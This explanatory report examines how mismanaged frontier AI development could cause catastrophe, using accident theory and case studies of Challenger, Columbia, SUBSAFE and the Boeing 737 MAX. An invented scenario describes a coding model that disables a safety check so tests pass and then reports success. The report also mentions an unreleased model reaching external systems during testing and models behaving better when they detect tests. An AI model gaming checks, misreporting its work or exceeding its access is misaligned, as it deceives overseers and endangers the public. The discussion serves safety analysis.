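# How Mismanaged AI Development Could Lead to Catastrophe: Historical Cases, Recent Incidents and Written Scenarios

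## What mismanagement of frontier AI means, and how it could cause a catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the programmes that build them. A handful of companies run the leading programmes, and governments treat the results as a matter of national security. The people in charge decide how fast to build, what to test, who may use an unfinished model and when to release it. Those decisions can lead to severe harm even when nobody intends it. Sociologists and engineers have studied this problem in mines, reactors, aircraft and spacecraft since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

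Mismanagement here means decisions, omissions or structures that leave a known or knowable danger unchecked and that the people running a programme have the power to change. It excludes misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal who uses a model to help with a break-in, because the criminal is responsible for that harm. It also excludes purely technical failures, which no reasonable amount of checking would have found in time. These distinctions are not always clear in practice. If executives released the model knowing that its filters against hacking requests did not work, their decision also contributed to the criminal's success. After any accident, people will also disagree about whether the danger was knowable.

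OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, could cause far more harm.

### Who decides, and where they can stop

The same document shows how one company divides the work. OpenAI published this safety framework, a policy tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Safety staff test each model against tiers of capability in areas such as cyber offence and biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Executives weigh that advice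 against the schedule. The board's safety committee reviews material changes to the framework. When something goes wrong, response teams investigate and contain it, and much then depends on how much authority the people on call have.

Regulators receive reports of the most serious incidents, though OpenAI itself assesses whether an incident meets the legal test for reporting. Security agencies matter where the relevant knowledge is secret. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

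A company can hold back a model at several stages: training, testing, internal deployment (the company's own use of a model, including one it has not released) and release. OpenAI did so at the training stage in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. Controls on internal deployment look weaker, although a model can do damage from inside the company before any customer has seen it. OpenAI's framework covers models that the company has released, but unreleased ones only "in some cases", where the worry is that a model might evade the people overseeing it.

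Stopping at any decision point delays a developer, and the delay seems worse in a race, where each developer fears that caution will let a rival win. OpenAI says it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop, which suggests that developers still lack a shared rule.

### From a decision to a disaster

Here, a pathway is a chain of four links: a management decision, a missing safeguard, a dangerous event and large-scale harm. An invented case shows how each link leads to the next.

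Suppose a company has trained a new coding model and hears that a rival will release one within days. Its executives let staff use the model at once, although the tool for monitoring its actions won't be ready for three weeks. Without that tool, nobody watches the model overnight. The engineer on call also needs a director's approval to cut off its access. One team asks the model to clear a backlog of faults in a free software library that electricity companies use in their control rooms. The model makes the tests pass by switching off a safety check that kept failing. It reports success, and an automatic process sends the new version to everyone who uses the library. During a cold spell two weeks later, a fault that the check would have caught spreads from one substation to the next. Several regions lose power for days, and more than fifty people die.

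This is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The developers wanted working software, but the model aimed only to pass the tests. It is not a case of loss of control, since anyone with the right password could have shut the model off. The executives could have waited three weeks, the director could have given the engineer authority in advance, and the electricity companies could have tried the update on one machine first. The last step is also plausible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a badly formatted update to a popular security tool crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

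Investigators who look for a chain of events like this one tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's error and overlook the conditions that produced both. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this lesson from the engineer Nancy Leveson. In the invented case, investigators would probably stop at the engineer on call. The pathway is useful for laying out what happened, but explaining why sensible people allowed each step requires a theory of organisations.

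### Three theories of organisational accidents

In the foundational book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner explained disasters as failures of foresight, starting from public inquiries into three major accidents. According to the retrospective *Barry Turner*, a disaster starts from a normal state in which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During an incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. A trigger then exposes the gap between beliefs and reality, the disaster begins, rescuers improvise, and an inquiry leads people to revise their shared beliefs. Turner also listed reasons people miss the signs during incubation: they focus on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, dismiss complaints from outsiders, lose information in complicated work, let rules go out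 of date, and are reluctant to fear the worst.

Turner thought that one person's mistake is rarely enough to cause a disaster. The person also needs time and the unwitting help of a large organisation's resources. Turner added that powerful groups get to specify which hazards count. A company that writes its own safety framework has this power.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow started from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and examined the structure of the technology itself. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines his two key terms. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly grasp. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly alters the rest.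 In a system with both, small failures combine and spread faster than people can understand them. Perrow called the results system accidents and held that they are inevitable, hence "normal". He argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards may not help because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Mismanagement matters only to the extent that managers can prevent accidents, and Perrow's theory suggests that sometimes they can't. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that better ones make a system simpler. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. People can therefore choose how tightly a system is coupled. The executives in the invented case chose tight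 coupling when they let a model's work go to power companies with no pause for review. Perrow's claim was also narrower than its reputation. *Barry Turner* quotes a passage in which Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that somebody could have prevented, and only "a substantial minority" from unexpected interactions.

In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker, who studies human factors in aviation, describes drift into failure as the gradual movement of everyday operations towards the edge of what is safe, under pressure from scarce resources and competition. His example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed because it wasn't greased enough. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours by 1985,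 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 it was changed to eight months, or about 2,550 hours at Alaska's rate of flying. The interval between inspections for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to 9,550, with the regulator's agreement.

The screw recovered from the ocean floor showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, which complicates Dekker's claim that nobody broke a rule. But the scheduled interval had lengthened more than eightfold by lawful steps, and Dekker's explanation of how is persuasive. An airline can immediately measure the money it saves by skipping maintenance but not the safety it gives up, and each uneventful flight seems to confirm that it gave up none. Incident reports do not reveal this gradual change, because what counts as an incident changes with the schedule. Before 1985, going 5,000 hours without a wear inspection might have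 counted as an incident, but a decade later an inspection at 5,000 hours would have been ahead of schedule.

### Knowing trade-offs and honest drift

Two kinds of manager might have approved early use of the model in the invented case. The first has read the warnings, roughly estimated the risk and judged the lead over the rival to be worth it. Scholars of corporate crime call this person an "amoral calculator". The second remembers that the company used its last three models without monitoring and nothing happened. This manager has come to see monitoring as paperwork and sincerely believes the plan is safe.

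*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second manager is the one to worry about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in a study of the 1986 *Challenger* launch to describe how a breach of a safety norm comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. The distinction between the two managers matters for remedies because heavy fines may influence an executive who weighs the risks but do little to influence one who sees none.

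Real cases do not always fit neatly into either drift or calculation. Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of drift, yet they also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them under commercial pressure, which sounds closer to calculation. Many organisations probably contain both kinds of manager, and a trade-off that someone made knowingly can become routine a few years later.

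### Four mechanisms of drift

From the research on past accidents Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms, and they find all four in AI companies.

Pressure to meet a schedule or beat a rival is called production pressure when it makes safety work look like delay. Its worst effect is to reverse the burden of proof. A team should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, but under pressure the people who want to wait have to show that it is dangerous, usually with less time and evidence than they need.

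When a model passes its tests and its release causes no apparent problems, the company takes this as evidence that the model is safe and that the tests work. This past success gives the company false assurance about the next model, which is more capable. The airline that took each safe landing as proof that its maintenance schedule was safe made the same error.

Structural secrecy occurs when hierarchy and division of labour keep safety information from people who could act on it, even if nobody deliberately hides it. For example, a red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, may document a serious problem but have no authority over the release. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left several companies and complained publicly that the companies put products ahead of safety. These complaints are evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but they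 cannot show how often warnings failed to reach executives and how often executives heard them and disagreed.

Independent oversight means checking by a body that does not depend on the developer for its authority, access or funding. Barkett and colleagues think its erosion is perhaps the most advanced of the four, although AI had little independent oversight to begin with. Companies write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and judge the results. The knowledge needed to check their work comes from building frontier models, so it accumulates inside the companies, and outsiders fall further behind every year.

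The paper claims that, through these mechanisms, a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift, because the standards applied within those processes change. The required tests take place, the model passes, the advisory group meets and the executives sign, but no step in the procedure compares today's standard for approval with that of three years ago. Kroll and colleagues give an example from banking. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. It then changed the assumptions in its model, which an audit that checked only whether the bank performed stress tests would have missed. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after rising rates had forced it to sell bonds at a loss.

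For this reason, Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone will help. They want each step of a release to require new evidence of safety, and the power to halt a release to belong to people outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship.

The authors acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that this is happening now. The full record of a drift exists only after the disaster, and what outsiders can see today, such as revised safety frameworks and departing researchers, also fits companies that are learning as they go. The authors suggest checking whether a company revises its policies in response to new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or to a rival's moves, which would indicate drift. Nobody had yet run that test systematically when the authors wrote.

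The paper acknowledges other limits. An engineer can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model behaves. People in AI companies are also far more aware of these risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Finally, the paper treats companies and states as much the same, even though they are quite different.

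The way the evidence was selected also limits what it can show. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and they accept that such cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, made the general point that accident investigators examine only systems that failed, never similar ones that did not. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered. But the review gathered studies that had already applied the concept, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

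### Safe parts and unsafe systems

Kroll and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier from an engineering perspective. The AUC in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model performs, and they argue that the industry mistakes such scores for safety. They list six lessons from past disasters that AI developers have not learned: organisations perceive risk poorly, reward the wrong things, always rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to whoever operates the machine.

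The last two add most to the four mechanisms. A model that passes every benchmark can still contribute to an accident if it interacts badly with other sound components. In the invented case, the automatic update process worked exactly as its designers intended. On responsibility, Kroll and colleagues describe how an Uber test car struck and killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. A company that answers every worry by promising to keep a "human in the loop" may be arranging for that person to take the blame.

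Kroll and colleagues also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a firm produces documents, audits and codes of conduct that signal safety without reducing risk. This is a harsher criticism than drift, because a firm may be doing it knowingly.

They dismiss talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from the harm that flawed systems already do, but their reasoning about hazards does not depend on that view. The hazards they list concern deadlines, incentives and the handling of bad news. Their examples include disasters as large as Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, so it is hard to see why the same hazards would cause only small accidents in AI.

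Their most practical example, and a hopeful one, is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology platforms use to keep their services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and once it exceeds that "error budget", the company delays new features. Executives can still overrule the engineers, but custom discourages this and requires a written post-mortem. The arrangement holds because leaders commit to it before they are under pressure, and because downtime costs the company money. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that only outside force, such as regulation, will constrain the firm.

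## The space shuttle losses of 1986 and 2003

NASA, the American space agency, lost the space shuttle *Challenger* 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* as it returned from orbit on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. In both cases, the part that failed had caused trouble on earlier flights, and engineers had recorded it. Two public inquiries took testimony and published internal memos, so their reports show who knew about the trouble and who let the flights continue.

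### The O-ring seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Workers assembled each booster by stacking steel cases, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings.

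In a 1977 test, before the first flight, the joints opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, and a branch chief there sent a superior two memos of protest, to which the Commission found no reply. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once a joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one without a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver about a week before the next launch. Many managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

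Meanwhile, shuttles were returning with damaged rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody reported this to the top-level readiness review for the next flight. After two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. NASA kept flying with the margin of about 5% between those two figures.

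A safety test was probably making the damage more common. Workers checked the rings by blowing air into each joint, and from 1984 they used a higher pressure. The air opened holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could later jet through them onto the rubber. The Commission's flight records show damage or heating in the joints between cases on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because a gentler test might miss a bad seal.

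The flight of January 1985 was the coldest yet, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), and black soot got past the first ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made such a leak more likely, and judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis went to an intermediate review, but it was cut to a one-page chart that left out temperature before it reached the top-level review.

Three months later a ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that applies until someone resolves the problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know the constraint existed.

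By the summer of 1985 Thiokol's engineers had good reason to fear cold weather. In a bench test at 100°F, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. Engineer Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice president of engineering in writing that a similar failure in a joint between the rocket's cases would cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force but gave it little support, and one manager began an October progress report with the word "HELP!". Earlier, in August, Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had described the whole history of erosion to NASA headquarters and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission concluded that this briefing alone should have led to a repair before the next flight.

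### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the site, asked for a teleconference with Marshall. In the main session, which began at 8:45 p.m., the engineers explained that cold rubber would be slow to fill the gap. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, the vice president who had received Boisjoly's warning, recommended waiting to launch until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

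Marshall's managers objected, according to their testimony to the Rogers Commission. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy replied that the shuttle had flown 24 times under rules that set no minimum temperature for the joints, and that the new limit might ground it until April. A flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, which was a reasonable technical objection to the limit. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

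Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

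At every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that its boosters were fit to fly. Explaining how his position had changed that night, Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." No engineer could have proved it, because a cold joint might well hold. When *Challenger* flew, only one of the six joints between cases failed.

Several people could still have stopped the launch. Reinartz's deputy had advised warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Reinartz chose not to. Near midnight he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might delay the ships collecting the spent boosters, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy said that nobody had broken a launch rule, so the question belonged at his level, where he thought they had resolved it. The launch director testified that he would have called off the launch if he had known. The joints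 were at about 31°F when *Challenger* lifted off.

Better analysis might have changed the argument. The managers compared only the flights on which rings had suffered damage and saw no link with temperature. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, the link was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage or heating, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven affected flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the groups were chosen after seeing the data. Thiokol's engineers, who wanted to wait, had not made this comparison either, so they did not know that the data they had supported a much stronger case.

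### Vaughan's explanation

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. This summary is close to the view that reckless managers gambled with the crew's lives.

Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance", offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). As Barkett and colleagues summarise it, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, because the information their organisation gave them supported that belief. The history of the O-rings fits this closely. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and decided they had a reason to accept it. After the next flight returned safely, only worse damage seemed to need an explanation.

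The dissenters' conduct is good evidence for this account. McDonald argued for delay on the eve of the launch, but seven weeks earlier he had asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, while noting that a full solution was some way off. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with launching at ordinary temperatures. It would be hard to explain why the engineers who worried most had gone along with the managers for so long if the managers had been knowingly gambling.

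Vaughan's account seems to explain the years before the launch better than the night before it. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts, but four executives overruled their own engineers within half an hour, which looks more like giving way to pressure than drift. Both explanations matter for prevention. If NASA had replaced every manager on the call, their successors would have inherited the same criteria for acceptable damage.

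### What 24 safe flights could prove

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked NASA staff how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any one flight. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the figure at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

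Estimates of the risk of failure for the main engines alone varied almost as widely. Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Management again put it at 1 in 100,000. Past launches of solid-fuel rockets supported the higher estimates, since 121 of nearly 2,900 launched for all purposes had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring this rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

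By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which sounds reassuring. Suppose that every flight has the same chance of failure, $p$, and that flights do not affect one another. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then $(1-p)^{24}$. To find the largest $p$ that the record leaves reasonably plausible, set this equal to 5%:

$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05$, so $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$.

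After 24 safe flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure was about 12% per flight, so the record could not rule out a risk of one in nine. Dividing three by the number of safe trials gives approximately the same bound. By that rule, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support management's figure at the same level of confidence.

The 24 safe flights before the 1986 loss also could not show whether managers or engineers were right about the risk. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should have moved only slightly towards the managers' figure after those flights.

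The calculation also favors NASA because it treats all flights as alike. The 25th launch was 22 degrees colder than any before it, so earlier successes were weak evidence of how the shuttle would perform in such conditions. Counting only losses also leaves out the erosion found in the rings of returning boosters. Officials were reassured by a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so the crack is evidence that they have misunderstood something.

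### Foam strikes and the loss of *Columbia*

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint, and the shuttle flew 87 times without another loss. By the same arithmetic, this record was compatible with a risk of up to 3.4% per flight. Yet in September 2001 a senior official testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

The next fatal fault was in the insulating foam on the external fuel tank. During *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off and punched a hole in the heat shield of the left wing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Shuttle report calls for NASA overhaul*. Hot gas entered the hole during the return to Earth and destroyed the shuttle.

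The original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows how NASA came to accept violations of that requirement. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that workers had to replace more than 300. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had expected this. But the shuttle landed safely, as it did on the flights that followed. Of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable photographs, 65 showed foam loss. Staff began to call the strikes "in-family", meaning a known problem they believed they understood, and to treat them as a repair job between flights.

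NASA's paperwork made it easier to keep flying despite foam loss. In 1983 a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the external fuel tank near the struts that join it to the shuttle. NASA's rules required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case because workers had repaired the tiles, without recording why the foam had come off. After another loss from the same place in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another declared that foam loss was not a safety issue. Nobody noticed two later losses until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA review its films.

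In October 2002, a piece from this area struck one of the boosters hard enough to leave a dent about three inches deep. NASA kept flying the shuttle instead of waiting until it understood the cause, partly because managers wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on schedule. *Columbia* launched three months later.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, a team of engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the wing. Managers decided the pictures were unnecessary. They had concluded that the damage was a maintenance matter before anyone had analysed it, and they assumed that nothing could help the crew if the damage was serious. The board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew.

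### Why the reforms after 1986 did not last

The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office that was independent of the programmes it checked and had direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office within weeks but never gave it that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's audit agency pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

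Budget cuts then weakened what remained of NASA's safety oversight. Over about a decade the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power. A 1996 contract moved much of the safety work to a private company, and NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspections. An advisory panel reviewed the change that year and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. By 2003 a single manager at the Johnson Space Center held safety roles for the center, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, so he had to review his own work in a role that was meant to be independent.

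*Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (Government Executive, 2003) reports the board's conclusion that the same flawed practices had continued for 20 years and contributed substantially to both accidents. The board often called this a problem of culture, which is hard to measure. *NASA Cultures*, part of a later volume of NASA history, quotes the political scientist Todd La Porte calling organisational culture a "slippery concept". The board's findings about money and authority are more useful, because an outsider can check who pays the safety staff and whether they can stop a launch.

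### SUBSAFE and the objection that only disasters are studied

Perrow's complaint that investigators examine only the systems that failed applies to the shuttle inquiries too. Ignored warnings, deadlines and waivers may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly answered this objection by examining three programmes that ran comparable risks and had mostly avoided accidents.

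The closest comparison was SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent submarines from flooding, which the US Navy set up two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until inspectors had recertified it. The Navy therefore required evidence that a submarine was sound, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to find evidence that their rocket booster was not.

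SUBSAFE also prevents a programme manager, who has a budget and a schedule to meet, from relaxing a safety requirement alone. The technical authority responsible for the requirement must agree, and so must a separate organisation that audits compliance. The board judged SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure and found that it granted few waivers. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready and could also waive the constraint on launching them.

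The Navy lost one more nuclear submarine, *Scorpion*, in 1968, but it had not completed SUBSAFE certification. The board names no later loss. It also examined the Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the accident rate at about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, so this record is real evidence of safety, unlike the 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*. Since 1996 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident. NASA had no comparable training for its own engineers, and its senior managers had recently attended the Navy's course.

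The board's third example is the Aerospace Corporation, an independent research centre that checks Air Force rockets from design to launch and must state in writing that each one is ready. The board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in the rockets or in how much the customers spent.

The board chose its examples because they had succeeded, which introduces its own selection bias, and submarines differ from spacecraft in many ways. A comparison within NASA avoids some of these problems. Feynman found that the shuttle's flight software was in far better shape than its boosters or engines. A separate group tested the programmers' work as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. Only about six such errors had turned up in the programme's history.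 The software and booster teams worked for the same agency under the same flight schedule, so the independent testing probably made a real difference. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the software had done so well.

Researchers would still have to look for normalization of deviance in a broad sample of organisations, including ones that have had no accidents, to find out how often it ends in disaster. But the comparisons make it much harder to argue that every large organisation ignores warnings and routinely grants waivers.

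### High-reliability theory against Perrow

High-reliability theory holds that a well-designed and well-managed organisation can make up for human error and avoid catastrophe even with dangerous technology. Perrow denied this for complex, tightly coupled systems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used both theories and decided that neither fully explained the loss of *Columbia*. It preferred high-reliability theory as a guide to how NASA should behave, partly because managers who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could prevent. It also adopted Perrow's warning about adding more and more safeguards.

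The shuttle losses are poor examples of Perrow's system accidents. In each case, a single part failed in a way that staff had seen for years, and pausing to fix it would probably have prevented the disaster. The leak test that damaged the putty fits his theory better, because it was a safeguard that added to the danger.

The Navy's record supports high-reliability theory, but it cannot refute Perrow, who never said how soon an accident must come. High-reliability theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say after an accident that the organisation was not reliable enough. The board describes the theory as assuming that reliable components add up to a reliable system, an assumption that Kroll and colleagues consider one of the AI industry's mistakes. The practical difference is fairly small for someone running a programme, because both theories support slowing down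 when a system does something unexpected.

### What carries over to AI testing

AI developers can test far more often than NASA could fly. If a company runs a model through 3,000 simulated tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. That is a much tighter bound than NASA ever had for the shuttle, but it may not be tight enough, because a model that fails at that rate while handling a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times.

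The bound also holds only if real tasks resemble the tests, and *Challenger* failed in weather that no earlier flight had encountered. Unlike NASA's boosters, an AI model may also detect when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

The safe release of earlier AI models is weaker evidence about the next model than the shuttle's record was about its next flight. NASA had flown roughly the same machine 24 times, but each new frontier model has different abilities, so five safe releases don't amount to five tests of the sixth model.

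Barkett and colleagues also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone who is not under pressure to release the product. Under such a rule, Boisjoly's objection would have reached someone other than the managers who had just overruled it.

SUBSAFE would be harder to copy in full. Naval engineers can define a watertight hull and inspect one, but nobody can yet write a comparable specification for an AI model's behaviour. The Navy also owns its submarines and can keep one in shallow water without losing business to a rival.

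However, dividing authority the way SUBSAFE does requires no new science. Mulloy's six waivers never appeared in the launch papers, so the officials who approved Challenger's last flight could not see that the exception had become routine. An AI company could require someone outside the release team to sign each exception to its safety framework, and show the full list of exceptions to whoever approves the next model.

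## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Unlike NASA, which judged for itself whether the shuttle was fit to fly, Boeing needed certification from an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), before it could sell an airliner. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

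*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of the decisions behind the two 737 MAX crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on interviews and some 600,000 pages of records.

### New engines on an old airframe

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told staff that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing should probably design a new small aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had committed to a 737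 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that adding the engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

Updating a proven aircraft was a reasonable choice, but Boeing then made a promise that influenced many later decisions. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the older 737. Airlines save money when pilots can switch without this training. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The chief project engineer later called avoiding the training a "design objective". When an engineer proposed a backup airspeed indicator in 2013, managers refused, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

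### How MCAS grew

The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowered the nose when the plane pitched up too steeply. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time.

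Comparing both sensors would have made a false alarm much less likely. If each sensor misreads on one flight in 100,000 and the two fail independently, both will misread on only about one flight in 10 billion. The software can switch itself off whenever they disagree. Boeing adopted a two-sensor design after the crashes.

Before then, Boeing counted on pilots to notice an unwanted dive and stop it. FAA guidance assumes that they will react within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018, but the House investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to.

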